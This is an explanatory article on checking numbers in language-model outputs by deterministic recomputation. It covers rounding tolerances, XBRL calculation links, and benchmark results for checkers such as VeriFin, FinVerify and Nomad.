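# Deterministic recomputation of quantitative claims in language model outputs

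## What does it mean to recompute a number that a language model has written?

Deterministic recomputation is a way of checking the numbers in text that a language model has written. A program picks out each figure, looks it up or recalculates it from the underlying data, and compares the two values. The texts are mostly financial memos, news copy and research papers, whose readers often have neither the data nor the time to check. Most direct evidence on how well this works dates from 2025 and 2026. It comes largely from benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with known answers), and there have been few controlled trials in real use.

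A quantitative claim is a statement that asserts a number, or a comparison or trend that depends on numbers. "Revenue was $4.5 billion" is a quantitative claim, and so is "revenue grew faster than costs", even though it contains no digits. The checker is the system that tests these claims, either while the model is writing or after it has finished.

### How a wrong figure gets into the text

A language model writes in tokens, which are short chunks of characters, and picks each one from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. It writes numbers the same way. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5 splits a run of digits into groups of three from the left, so that 4478 becomes "447" and "8". Picking tokens this way does not guarantee that the resulting number is arithmetically correct.

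*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that determines its last digit exactly. When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the standard method taught in school, carrying the one. A model's explanation of a calculation is therefore weak evidence about the calculation, so a checker has to redo the sum instead of relying on the explanation.

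People call the resulting errors "numerical hallucination", which *Benford's Curse* (2025) points out has no agreed definition. The term covers several different faults, all of which can occur even when the model has the right data.

Language models rarely miscopy numbers. In samples of 100 responses per model to problems with very long numbers, *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found four copying errors from one small model, one each from three others and none from GPT-4o. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) found that digits and arithmetic from three recent financial agents matched the cited company filing in 95 to 99% of scorable claims. Rare errors can still matter. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) cites a case where a model received an altered drug dosage and sometimes "corrected" it to a different value.

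Misrounding and miscalculation were much more common in the chat models of 2025. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on 500 everyday calculations, and they got between 45 and 63% right. Rounding problems made up 35% of the errors and calculation slips 33%. In one question, $50,000 earns 5% a year, compounded weekly, for 18 months, and the correct final balance is $53,892.27. ChatGPT-5 gave $53,908.65 and DeepSeek V3.2 gave $53,890.45. Both errors are hard to spot by eye.

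Language models also make up numbers. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), a base model made up currency amounts in 5.4% of 240 test samples, while a version with extra training on financial material did so in 82.5%.

Language models have become much better at raw arithmetic since ORCA. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested models on 220 problems, with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers up to 20 digits long. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. Ordinary reports need much simpler arithmetic, so the best models should rarely make outright calculation errors in them. But GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers looked exactly like its right ones. The models also had ample room to write out their working, whereas a percentage in the middle of a sentence may get none. Without written reasoning, most models get three-digit multiplication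 right more than 90% of the time, but five-digit multiplication is beyond even frontier models, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

### One sentence, recomputed

Suppose a company's accounts show revenue of $4,012 million last year and $4,478 million this year, and a model writes that "revenue rose 12% to $4.5 billion".

The $4.5 billion needs only a lookup: 4,478 million is 4.478 billion, which rounds to 4.5. The 12% needs a calculation:

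(4,478 − 4,012) / 4,012 = 466 / 4,012 ≈ 11.6%

That rounds to 12%, so both claims in the sentence are correct. A reader of the memo, however, would have to start from the rounded figures. Growth from 4.0 to 4.5 is 12.5%, which becomes 13% or 12% depending on the convention for rounding a half. XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* notes that both conventions are in use. A checker that works from rounded inputs can therefore reject a correct sentence. Calculating from the source values and rounding once, at the end, avoids this problem.

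Some difference between the claimed and the recomputed value is clearly acceptable, and the largest such difference is the tolerance. Accountants' software had to settle this long ago. XBRL is the tagging standard in which companies file financial figures with a machine-readable concept, period and unit, and XBRL International, the body behind it, finalised a new rule for rounded numbers in February 2023. Under its *Calculations 1.1* specification, a value v reported to d decimal places stands for every number in the interval

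[v − 0.5 × 10⁻ᵈ, v + 0.5 × 10⁻ᵈ]

which is to say, half a unit of the last digit either way. "$4.5 billion" then covers 4.45 to 4.55, and "12%" covers 11.5 to 12.5. The recomputed 4.478 and 11.6 both fall inside.

Checkers differ on whether the source's precision or the claim's precision determines how much rounding to allow. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026), which checks answers about company filings, allows a difference of half a unit in the last place that the filing reports. For accounts in whole millions of dollars, that is half a million dollars. Read literally, the rule would reject "$4.5 billion" for a reported $4,478 million, because the difference is $22 million. Zhu and colleagues compare at the precision of the claim, so their method would accept it. Solatorio uses a declared policy, which can require exact equality, allow rounding to a set number of places, or allow a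 wider margin if the text includes a word such as "about". The choice of policy can change the result. In Solatorio's paper, Philippine growth of 5.7% written as 6% appears first as an example of numeric hallucination and later as a number that passes under a policy of rounding to whole percentages.

A value match means that the claimed digits agree with a number in the source, within the allowed rounding. The digits would still match if the model had written that *profit* rose 12% to $4.5 billion, or had attached the same figures to the wrong year or to a subsidiary. The error would be in the binding, which is the link between a number and what it measures: the entity, quantity, period, unit and scope (for example, one subsidiary or the whole group). A misattributed number is a real number from the source that the text attaches to the wrong thing.

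Testing the binding requires a provenance record, which links the claim to the exact source entry and calculation behind it. For the 12% figure, the record would contain two table cells, each with its row label, year and unit, and the formula that combines them.

### Consistency, agreement and re-execution

"Checking the numbers" can mean three different things.

A test of internal consistency checks whether the numbers in a text could all be true together, and it needs nothing but the text. Psychologists were using such tests, including statcheck and GRIM, well before language models wrote papers. The test takes little work, but it can miss errors. Given rounding, revenue that went "from $4.0 billion to $4.5 billion" could have grown by anything from 9.9% to 15.2%, so a memo that puts the growth at 10% passes even if that figure is wrong. A test that ignores rounding can also be too strict,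 because correctly rounded figures may not add up exactly. XBRL International describes this as a normal result.

To check that a number agrees with its source, the checker needs the accounts themselves, which it searches for 4,478. This catches a wrong revenue figure but cannot check the 12%, because no cell in the table contains it. The source also has to be independent of the model. *Vibe-Trading* (2026), which describes a system for AI trading agents, does not accept as evidence any file that the model wrote or edited, even if its contents match a file from the calculation engine. Otherwise a model could write a number into a file and then cite the file.

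Re-execution runs the calculation again from its inputs. For the memo, this means one subtraction and one division, while for a research paper it may mean running an entire analysis script. Lookup and re-execution both count as recomputation, but a consistency test does not, because it doesn't use the source.

Here are four versions of the sentence against the same accounts:

| What the model writes | Internal consistency | Dollar figures against the source | Growth re-executed from the source |
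|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose 12%, from $4.0bn to $4.5bn | pass | pass | pass |
| Revenue rose 10%, from $4.0bn to $4.5bn | pass | pass | fail |
| Revenue rose 12%, from $4.2bn to $4.7bn | pass | fail | pass |
| Profit rose 12%, from $4.0bn to $4.5bn | pass | pass, on digits alone | pass, on digits alone |

Only a check of the binding catches the last row.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) raises the question of whether the experiment described in a research paper actually produced the reported numbers. Consistency tools test whether reported numbers agree with each other, and the usual fact-checking benchmarks test whether claims agree with some outside text, but neither tests this. When the researchers were human, a reader could seldom find out, because the raw outputs stayed on someone's computer. AI research agents can leave all their files behind, and a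 checker can search them.

### Fixed rules and language-model judges

A deterministic check applies fixed rules or executes code, and gives the same verdict every time for the same inputs. An alternative is a language-model judge, a second model that decides whether a claim is supported. A judge can handle loose wording and needs no formula, but its verdicts can change between identical runs. Engineers often set a judge's "temperature" to zero so that it always picks the most probable token, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that commercial model services still give varying outputs at that setting. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared identical runs of four such judges and found that verdicts changed on 0.13% of items for the steadiest judge and 5 to 10% for the least steady.

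A repeatable check isn't necessarily accurate, because a rule with the wrong formula is wrong every time. Usually, only the later part of the process is deterministic. In VeriFin, a language model reads the question and proposes which facts and formula to use, and the system tests that proposal against the filing. Only after the facts and formula are fixed does the process become deterministic, with a solver that always returns the same verdict for them.

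VeriFin can accept a claim, reject it, or abstain when facts or a formula are missing. If last year's column were missing from the accounts, a checker could still accept the $4.5 billion but would have to abstain on the 12%. Its coverage, the share of claims it accepts or rejects, would be one in two. Some studies count only the claims that the checker certifies, which gives a lower figure. Hall and colleagues most want to avoid false accepts, which are incorrect claims that the checker passes, and abstaining is one way to avoid them.

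### Moving the arithmetic out of the model

*PAL* (2022), short for program-aided language models, describes an alternative to having the model do the arithmetic itself. The model writes a small program, and an ordinary Python interpreter runs it. For the revenue sentence, the model would write an expression that subtracts 4,012 from 4,478 and divides the result by 4,012, and the interpreter would return about 0.116.

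Doing the arithmetic in fixed code helps a good deal. *CIFQA* (Parekh, Tiwari and Saxena, 2026) describes a system for questions about bank deposits in which language models read the question and plan the calculation, while fixed Python code looks up rates, counts days and compounds interest. It got 95.5% of 101 calculation questions right. GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answering directly with the formulas and rate tables in the prompt, got 45, 70 and 84%. The comparison somewhat favors the pipeline, which was built for the task, while the other models had only a single prompt. A more telling result is that the same pipeline fell to 69% with a smaller language model. The Python code had not changed, so the extra errors must have come from the language model misreading questions or passing the wrong inputs to the code.

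The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an interpreter will run a program even if the program is wrong. If the program divides the 466 million by this year's revenue instead of last year's, it returns 10.4%, which is the wrong figure even though the division is correct. Mohsenvand's Sketchpad system carries out every arithmetic step with proven exactness, but its conversational version still set up the wrong calculation for about 7% of word problems. Errors can also occur after a correct calculation, when the model copies the result into its prose. When Bie and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a code tool, the remaining errors came from the model skipping the tool or miscopying its output.

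So the finished sentence still needs checking, and the checker should not use the model's formula, or it will confirm the 10.4%. Hall and colleagues take the formula from the question, the calculation links in the filing or documented definitions, never from the answer being checked.

Even then, a passing verdict means only that the sentence agrees with the accounts. The accounts may be misstated. Or they may be correct, but the whole 12% may come from a company bought in March, in which case the figure would not support a memo's claim that demand is rising. Solatorio disclaims any guarantee that the data are true or the reasoning sound, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues say much the same of experiments. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), language models repeatedly analysed one dataset for one task, but handled missing values differently and included different records. The slopes they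 estimated differed in size and even in sign. A checker that re-ran any one of those scripts on the same data would reproduce that script's slope, whether positive or negative.

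## How does a checker get from a sentence to a verdict?

To check a sentence, a program must find the claim in it, put the number into a standard form, and identify the entity, quantity and period it describes. It must then find the matching entries in the source, choose a formula, calculate the value and compare it with the claimed one before it can accept, reject or abstain. Mistakes can happen at every step. Some show up later as a mismatch, while others reach the verdict undetected.

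VeriFin covers most of these steps, and Hall and colleagues describe it in enough detail to follow one number all the way through. One of their test questions asks for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025. Apple's *2025 Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report that the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), lists two components in millions of dollars: research and development, and selling, general and administrative costs. Their sum is

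34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151

so a memo that puts Apple's operating expenses at $62,151 million is correct.

### Finding the claim and reading it

VeriFin starts from a question and a single number, so it doesn't have to find claims in a longer text. A checker for a whole report does, and language models are the obvious tool. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026) compares the claims that four models extracted from stock-market listing documents with the claims that people had marked. Depending on the type of claim, GPT-6 Luna found 45 to 80% of the marked claims, and Gemma 4 31B, the best of the four, found 58 to 92%. The models also merged separate claims and left out parts of others. Dollar figures are probably easier to spot than a company's promises. A simple search for digits would find nearly all of them, but it would miss claims stated without numbers, such as "revenue grew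 faster than costs".

A claim missed during extraction never gets a verdict, not even an abstention, and no later step can recover it. It also makes the checker's coverage look better than it is, unless someone counts the claims by hand. Extraction can also drop part of a claim. If the text says that revenue rose 12% excluding acquisitions, and the extracted claim omits "excluding acquisitions", every later step will check the wrong claim.

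The text's own citations don't solve this, because many claims have none. In the AI-written research reports that *DEER* (2025) evaluated, 37.5% of the verifiable claims had no explicit citation. Some checkers also sort claims by type at this stage. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes FinGround, which separates numerical, temporal, comparative and computational claims and recalculates only the computational ones.

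Next, the checker has to normalise the number. In Apple's income statement, most amounts are in millions of dollars, share counts are in thousands, and earnings per share are in plain dollars. The statement also shows losses in parentheses, so "(321)" in the row for other income means minus 321. A program that ignored the parentheses would calculate income before tax as 133,050 + 321 = 133,371 instead of the correct 132,729.

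The final comparison usually exposes mistakes like these, because the two values are far apart. But it doesn't show whether the claim is wrong or the checker misread it, so the checker may reject a correct claim. Scale errors can also slip through if the comparison is too loose. Guan and colleagues' FinVerify, a checker similar to VeriFin, tries the claimed value as it stands, divided by 100 and multiplied by 100, so that 12% matches 0.12. A real hundredfold error would also pass, so a separate rule about units and scale has to catch it.

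The checker also has to establish what the number measures. VeriFin's language model proposes a plan that names the metric, the period, the unit, the line items to look up and the formula. The period and the line items are easy to get wrong. Apple's fiscal 2025 ended on September 27, 2025, so it doesn't match the calendar year. Apple's balance sheet has two rows called "Term debt", one for $12,350 million under current liabilities and one for $78,328 million under non-current liabilities.

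VeriFin once checked a correct answer for fiscal 2025 against facts for fiscal 2026. In another case, it treated property and equipment net of depreciation as the gross amount and adjusted for depreciation a second time. Both binding errors caused false rejections, which a person can at least investigate. A worse error occurs if the model that wrote the answer and the model that planned the check misread the question in the same way, because the numbers then agree and no later step can detect the mistake.

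### Locating the source entries

VeriFin searches only the filing in question. For each line item, it looks for passages with a similar meaning and for table rows with matching labels, and a second model re-ranks the results. These passages go to the language models that write the answer and plan the check, but the numbers for the check come from the filing's XBRL facts.

An operand is a number that goes into the calculation, and VeriFin has three ways of matching an operand to an XBRL concept:

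1. It uses the filing's own calculation links, if they identify the concept.
2. Otherwise it consults a hand-built list that connects common financial terms to XBRL concepts.
3. If that also fails, it compares words. It accepts a concept only if the concept's label contains every word of the row label, and picks the one with the fewest extra words.

The fact must also have the right period and unit. For Apple, VeriFin needs research and development expense in dollars for the year that ended on September 27, 2025, and selling, general and administrative costs in the same unit for the same year.

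Once VeriFin has found the fact, it replaces the figure the language model read from the table with the filed value. If the model misread 34,550 as 34,450, this corrects the error. VeriFin also stores the concept, period, unit, filing number and fact identifier as the provenance record for that operand.

Finding the right concept may not be enough, because a filing can contain several facts for the same concept and period. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a rule-based system, with no language model, that entered a contest on checking XBRL filings. For each case, the system had to return the value the company reported and the value implied by the filing's own calculation relationships. It processed 680 development cases in 1.4 seconds and scored 95.29% on the final test. Its remaining errors were concentrated in cases where several facts,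 such as figures for different parts of a company, fitted the question equally well. Calculation cannot resolve this ambiguity, because every candidate is a real filed fact.

Sometimes the filed fact is wrong. The SEC's *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019) describes a company that reported a public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors, of $800 million in its document and $8 billion in its XBRL data. A later SEC staff notice, reproduced by XBRL US (2025), mentions a float of $78 million that appeared in the data as $78. A checker that relied on the data would reject the correct $78 million. An XBRL checker might catch an error in a number that is part of a sum by comparing the sum with the filing's own total, but the public float is a standalone figure on the cover page.

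### Where the formula comes from

VeriFin ranks the sources it may take a formula from. An operation stated in the question comes first, followed by the filing's calculation links, a registry of standard metrics, and finally definitions in the filing's text. It abstains if the formula is still incomplete or ambiguous.

A calculation link is a machine-readable statement that a line item contributes to a total, with a weight of +1 or −1. Together, a total's links give the formula

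total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a line item and each w is its weight. Apple's operating expenses have two items, both with weight +1. For gross profit, revenue has weight +1 and cost of sales has weight −1.

In an example from Guan and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave Texas Instruments' total current assets for fiscal 2025 as $8,946 million, the sum of cash (3,225), short-term investments (1,656), receivables (1,963) and prepaid expenses (2,102). All four numbers are in the filing with the right date and unit, and the addition is correct. But the company's calculation links include a fifth item, inventories of 4,804, which brings the total to $13,750 million. Of FinVerify's applicable checks, only the one using the filing's formula caught the error.

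If Texas Instruments had left inventories out of its links, the same check would have passed the wrong answer. SEC rules require a link from a total to each line item shown with it, but XBRL US (2012) reported that many filings had incomplete links. The links are also limited to sums and differences within one period, as XBRL International explains, so they cannot provide the formula for a growth rate.

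For growth rates and ratios, VeriFin relies on the wording of the question or on its own registry of 59 metrics, whose definitions come from teaching materials, accounting standards and other documents. Ratios often have more than one reasonable definition. Guan and colleagues describe an AI agent that divided by total company revenue and put Caterpillar's Resource Industries segment at 19.1% of the business. Dividing by the combined revenue of the reportable segments gives 17.5%, the only figure they treat as correct. Both divisions are arithmetically correct, so recalculating them cannot show which one the reader needs.

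### Calculating and comparing

Arithmetic causes surprisingly few errors. Guan and colleagues used a language model to classify 190 wrong answers from finance agents and found only two with an arithmetic, sign or accounting-identity error. In one, the agent correctly calculated −27 + 21 = −6 but then reported a $6 million increase. By contrast, 145 answers had missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, and 32 used the wrong definition, method or interpretation. The model classified each answer in a single call and nobody checked the labels, so the proportions are rough, but the gap is very large.

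VeriFin hands the calculation to Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of mathematical conditions can all be true at once. The conditions are

(xᵢ = mᵢ for every i) and (v̂ = f(x)) and (|v̂ − v| ≤ τ)

where mᵢ is the filed value of operand i, f is the formula, v̂ is the recomputed value, v is the claimed value and τ is the tolerance. For Apple, this means

- x₁ = 34,550
- x₂ = 27,601
- v̂ = x₁ + x₂
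- |v̂ − v| ≤ 0.5

VeriFin accepts the claim if the figure in the memo is 62,151, because all four conditions can hold. If two digits are swapped and the figure is 61,251, the conditions cannot all hold, so VeriFin rejects the claim.

A calculator could do the same sum, and Guan and colleagues used plain recomputation instead of Z3 when they tested FinVerify on these questions. But the solver also returns a set of conflicting conditions, which can help a model correct its answer. Hall and colleagues gave rejected answers back to the models that had written them. Qwen3-30B corrected 46.3% on its first retry with the solver's feedback, compared with 6.5% when they simply asked it to revise. They scored the two kinds of retry on different subsets of answers, though, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

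VeriFin's half-unit tolerance, which is $0.5 million for Apple, works for a single rounded number but can fail for a sum of rounded numbers. XBRL International gives the example of a company with debtors of €12,141,123 and cash of €45,441,321, for a total of €57,582,444. Rounded to the nearest €0.1 million, these become 12.1, 45.4 and 57.6. But 12.1 + 45.4 is 57.5, which differs from the rounded total by €0.1 million, twice the half-unit tolerance.

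The ranges in XBRL International's rule solve this problem. Debtors lie between 12.05 and 12.15 and cash lies between 45.35 and 45.45, so their sum lies between 57.40 and 57.60. The reported total lies between 57.55 and 57.65. These ranges overlap, so the figures are consistent. When n items and their total are all rounded to the same place, the rule allows the reported total to differ from the sum of the reported items by up to (n + 1)/2 units in the last place.

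Other checkers use different rules. The contest that Beskorovainyi entered allows no difference in the calculated value. FinVerify allows a difference of up to one ten-thousandth of the larger of the two values. The table shows each rule applied to an Apple total that is $4 million too high and to the correctly rounded European total.

| Tolerance rule | Largest difference allowed for Apple | Wrong Apple total, $62,155m | Correct total, €57.6m |
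|---|---|---|---|
| None (contest) | $0 | reject | reject |
| Half a unit (VeriFin) | $0.5m | reject | reject |
| Overlapping ranges (XBRL International) | $1.5m | reject | accept |
| One ten-thousandth (FinVerify) | $6.2m | accept | reject |

Only checking whether the ranges overlap gives the right verdict in both cases. FinVerify's rule is too loose for Apple and too strict for the European company because it depends on how large the numbers are, not on how precisely each company reported them. However, the allowance grows with the number of items in a sum, so the range check can miss larger errors in longer sums.

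After the comparison, the checker must combine its results into one verdict. FinVerify accepts a claim only if every applicable check passes, rejects it if any check proves a violation, and abstains otherwise. A matching value therefore cannot make up for a missing source or a document from after the cut-off date.

### How VeriFin performed

VeriFin's abstention rate depended heavily on the questions. Hall and colleagues tested it on six language models' answers to three sets of questions. They built the first set, XBRLFiling, from the annual reports of 28 US companies. Each of its 600 questions asks for a subtotal, such as Apple's operating expenses, that they had removed from a financial statement. They selected the other two sets from existing benchmarks, with 67 questions from FinanceBench and 403 from TAT-DQA.

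| Question set | Questions | Abstention rate, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | 600 | 0 to 2.7% |
| FinanceBench selection | 67 | 18 to 51% |
| TAT-DQA selection | 403 | 20 to 38% |

VeriFin sometimes abstained because the model had not given a usable number. In other cases, VeriFin could not find a supported formula, or could not connect the question to the right facts, even though the filing contained them.

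VeriFin accepted no incorrect answers in any of the 18 combinations of model and question set, excluding answers whose correctness Hall and colleagues could not determine. On Qwen3-30B's answers to XBRLFiling, it accepted 304 correct answers and no incorrect ones, while a language-model judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 incorrect ones.

That judge is a fairly weak baseline, however. FinDVer, an earlier method in which a language model retrieves passages and reasons about them before giving its verdict, accepted about 260 of the correct answers and 34 incorrect ones, so VeriFin's lead over it is smaller.

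The results also change with a stronger model. GPT-5.5 answered 597 of the 600 XBRLFiling questions correctly. VeriFin rejected 40 of its answers, 37 of which were correct. VeriFin accepted 560 correct answers and no incorrect ones, while the language-model judge accepted 554 correct answers and one incorrect one. On TAT-DQA, the judge accepted 31 of GPT-5.5's incorrect answers and VeriFin accepted none, but VeriFin also accepted fewer correct ones, 282 against roughly 370. Whether VeriFin is the better choice there depends on how much harm a wrong number would do compared with the time needed to review the answers VeriFin doesn't accept.

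### How much the zero establishes

No errors among 304 accepted answers does not mean an error rate of zero. Suppose that 1% of the answers VeriFin accepts are really wrong. The chance of seeing none in a sample of 304 would be

0.99³⁰⁴ ≈ 0.047

or about one in 21. A true rate near 1% is therefore still compatible with the result. Hall and colleagues' own 95% confidence interval for the share of accepted answers that are correct runs from 98.8 to 100%. On FinanceBench, VeriFin accepted only ten answers from each of the two weakest models, and the interval starts at 69.2%. Pooling the six models doesn't help as much as it might seem to, because they all answered the same questions.

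GPT-5.5's results have the narrowest interval, with 560 accepted answers. But the model gave only three incorrect answers on XBRLFiling, so VeriFin had only three chances to make a false accept. Qwen3-30B's answers are a much better test, since VeriFin rejected 231 incorrect ones.

A bigger concern is that Hall and colleagues built XBRLFiling's questions from calculation relationships in company filings, and VeriFin uses the same kind of relationships to find its formula. If a company's relationships omitted a line item, the answer key and the checker could both omit it, and a wrong answer would count as a correct acceptance. The design also helps explain why VeriFin hardly ever abstained on this set, since every question has a formula in the filing.

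The existing benchmarks are only partly independent. Of the registry's 59 metrics, 19 are specific to FinanceBench, and the registry draws on FinanceBench's questions. Hall and colleagues kept only the TAT-DQA questions with a matching SEC filing and usable XBRL data. Claims in an ordinary memo are not filtered this way, so VeriFin would probably abstain more often on them than it did in these tests.

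In a partial outside test, Guan and colleagues ran FinVerify on the Claude Haiku 4.5 answers that Hall and colleagues had released, but retrieved the filings again and did not reuse VeriFin's formulas. On XBRLFiling, FinVerify accepted 485 answers, one of which was wrong. On FinanceBench, it accepted 33, four of which were counted as wrong, perhaps partly because of the answer key. In one case, the answer was 20.0 and the key read "approximately $20 billion". FinVerify is a different program, so this is not a replication of VeriFin, but it suggests that the general approach works when the filing contains the necessary data.

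FinVerify works much less well without those data. Guan and colleagues also tested it on TAT-QA, where it had only a table and some paragraphs, with no XBRL facts. It rejected four of 59 incorrect answers and accepted 43. Its ability to catch errors evidently comes mostly from the filed facts and formulas, and fixed rules alone add little.

### Turning the claim into a query

Many claims can't be checked against XBRL facts because their data are in a company database, a spreadsheet or a collection of customer reviews. A checker can instead have a language model translate the claim into a database query or a short program, then run it and compare the result with the text. Researchers have also applied this approach to news articles.

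*Evergreen* (2026) describes one such system. To check a claim about which location gets the most service complaints, for example, a language model first labels each review as a service complaint or not. Ordinary database operations then count the complaints and rank the locations, and a final operation tests whether the claim holds. The system can check rankings, counts and comparisons that no calculation link covers.

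The disadvantage is that the language model now chooses the formula. VeriFin tests its model's formula against documented sources, but a database has no comparable safeguard. It returns an error if a query names a column that doesn't exist, but it still returns a number if the query counts the wrong rows. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) reports on 288 queries whose meaning did not match the question. Of these, 129 filtered for the wrong rows, 44 combined tables incorrectly, and 31 used the wrong aggregate, such as a sum instead of an average.

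If a wrong query returns a different number from the claim, the checker rejects the claim, and someone may investigate and find the fault in the query. A wrong query is more dangerous when it returns the expected number. Suppose a company sells an item for $100 in January and refunds $20 in February. One accounting policy subtracts refunds in the month they happen, so January's net sales stay at $100. Another subtracts them from the month of the original sale, so January's net sales fall to $80. Until the refund, queries for both policies return $100 for January. If the company uses the second policy but the checker's query follows the first, the checker will keep approving $100 after the correct answer has become $80.

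Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*, measured how often a wrong query happens to return the right number. They had two small language models write queries in SQL, the standard database language, for definitions that differed in how they treated refunds, taxes, exchange rates and similar matters. In 144 of 192 query-definition pairs, the query broke the definition. In 63 of those 144, it still returned the right number on the current data, so running the query and comparing results would not have exposed the error.

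Their solution is to run each query on several small invented ledgers that show where definitions differ, such as one with a February refund for a January sale. With eight ledgers per query, the test exposed 137 of the 144 faulty pairings and rejected none of the 36 that agreed with their definitions on every ledger in the full test suite. But the test needs an approved definition that a computer can run. The same researchers point out that if such a definition covers the whole question, it is simpler to calculate the answer from it directly. The ledgers are most useful for old queries and for combinations that the approved definitions don't fully cover.

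Simpler rules also help, but they miss more errors. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes a system that checks whether a query uses permitted tables and columns, applies the required filters and the right period, and returns a plausible result. The rules rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed in development tests were wrong, as were 8 of the 24 that passed in validation. The rules applied before and after a query runs rely on the same metric definitions, so both sets can miss an error in a definition.

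## Why is finding the number in the source not enough?

A claim can be wrong even if a checker finds its number in the source. The number may match an unrelated value by chance, or it may be a real value attributed to the wrong thing.

### Matches by coincidence

Suppose a results file contains 2,000 three-digit values and a model writes a wrong three-digit number. If all 1,000 values from 000 to 999 are equally likely, each entry has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching it. The chance that at least one entry matches is

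1 − (1 − 1/1,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.135 ≈ 0.86

A checker that only searches the file would therefore accept about 86% of wrong numbers. If it also allowed a difference of one in the last digit, it would accept more than 99%. An exact search would accept far fewer wrong numbers if the source were smaller or the numbers were longer. The rate would be about 5% with 50 values in the source instead of 2,000, and about 0.2% with 2,000 six-digit values.

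These figures are only a guide, because real values are not spread evenly. Percentages and small round numbers are common, and a model's wrong numbers are usually plausible, which makes a chance match more likely.

Matching several numbers together is much stronger evidence than matching one. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), a paper on data recovered from charts, points out that adding values makes it more likely that at least one matches by chance, but less likely that they all do. If the 2,000 values form rows of three, a made-up row has less than a one in a million chance of matching any of them under the same uniform model. But if the language model copied a real row and gave it the wrong label, all three numbers would still match.

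Feng (2026), in *GT-FENG*, measured chance matches on real data. The questions concerned Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people with low incomes, whose income limits differ by state. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same wrong answer twice on 68 questions, and 47 of those answers equalled a limit in another state. To see how many matches to expect from any number of about that size, Feng replaced each wrong answer with nearby values and counted again. The resulting score is

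(O − N) / (W − N)

where W is the number of wrong answers, O is the number that match, and N is the number of matches expected from nearby values. The score for GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.50, which implies that N was about 26. Coincidence could therefore account for more than half of the 47 matches.

The problem gets worse when a question has fewer possible answers. When Feng turned the questions into yes-or-no questions for seven other models, each of the 910 wrong answers that a model gave twice matched several sources.

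Finding a wrong number in a source also doesn't establish where the model got it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave Oklahoma's 2025 limit for parents as 41% of the federal poverty level. That was wrong, but it was both Iowa's current limit and Oklahoma's limit in 2018. Someone with only the current limits for every state would conclude that the model had confused two states, while someone with only Oklahoma's records would conclude that it had used an outdated figure.

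### Searching near the citation

One way to reduce chance matches is to look first in the sources cited for the number. In *Nomad*, Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026) describe a system that explores document collections and writes reports about them. They score the reports on "numeric groundedness", using fixed rules and no language model.

The scoring program splits a report into sentences, table rows and list items. It extracts the numbers and puts them in a standard form, so that $1.5M becomes 1,500,000. It then searches for each number in a series of places, starting with the nearest citation, and gives a score that depends on where it finds the number:

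| Where the program finds the number | Score |
|---|---|
| In a source cited in the same sentence, row or list item | 1.0 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section, if the number has no citation of its own | 0.8 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the report, if the number has no citation of its own | 0.7 |
| In an earlier section of the report, or in the agent's research log | 0.5 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section, although the number has its own citation | 0.4 |
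| In a source cited elsewhere in the report, although the number has its own citation | 0.2 |
| Nowhere, and the program cannot open the cited sources | 0.1 |
| Nowhere | 0 |

The report's score is the average score of all its numbers. If four numbers score 1, 1, 0.4 and 0, the average is 0.6, which Jia and colleagues would report as 60 out of 100.

Searching the cited source for the number takes little computation and finds made-up numbers and citations to sources that don't contain the figure. But it only checks that the number appears in the source. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a sentence that reads "revenue grew 15%" would get full marks even though the 15% in its cited source is growth in the number of users.

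The rules can also penalise correct numbers. They look for the number itself, so a growth rate that the model calculated correctly from two revenue figures would score zero if no source contained it. They also give half marks to numbers that appear only in the agent's own earlier text or notes, which are not independent evidence.

Because of these limits, Jia and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the cited sources supported the reports' factual claims. On one collection of 50 research papers, Nomad scored 65.9 on numeric groundedness and OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored 64.7, but their scores from the judge were 45.5 and 82.4. The judge also covered names, dates and events, so the gap doesn't measure misattributed numbers alone. Still, the numeric scores alone would have made the two systems look equally reliable.

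### When the same number means different things

Even a citation to one exact table cell can mislead. *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an Intel report. A question asks for Intel's cumulative return in 2010 relative to a technology share index, which is 157 / 191 ≈ 0.82. The index was also 191 in 2011, so a citation to the 2011 column gives the right ratio but is evidence about the wrong year. In 27 of 192 calculations by GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, the answer was correct but the cited evidence did not support it.

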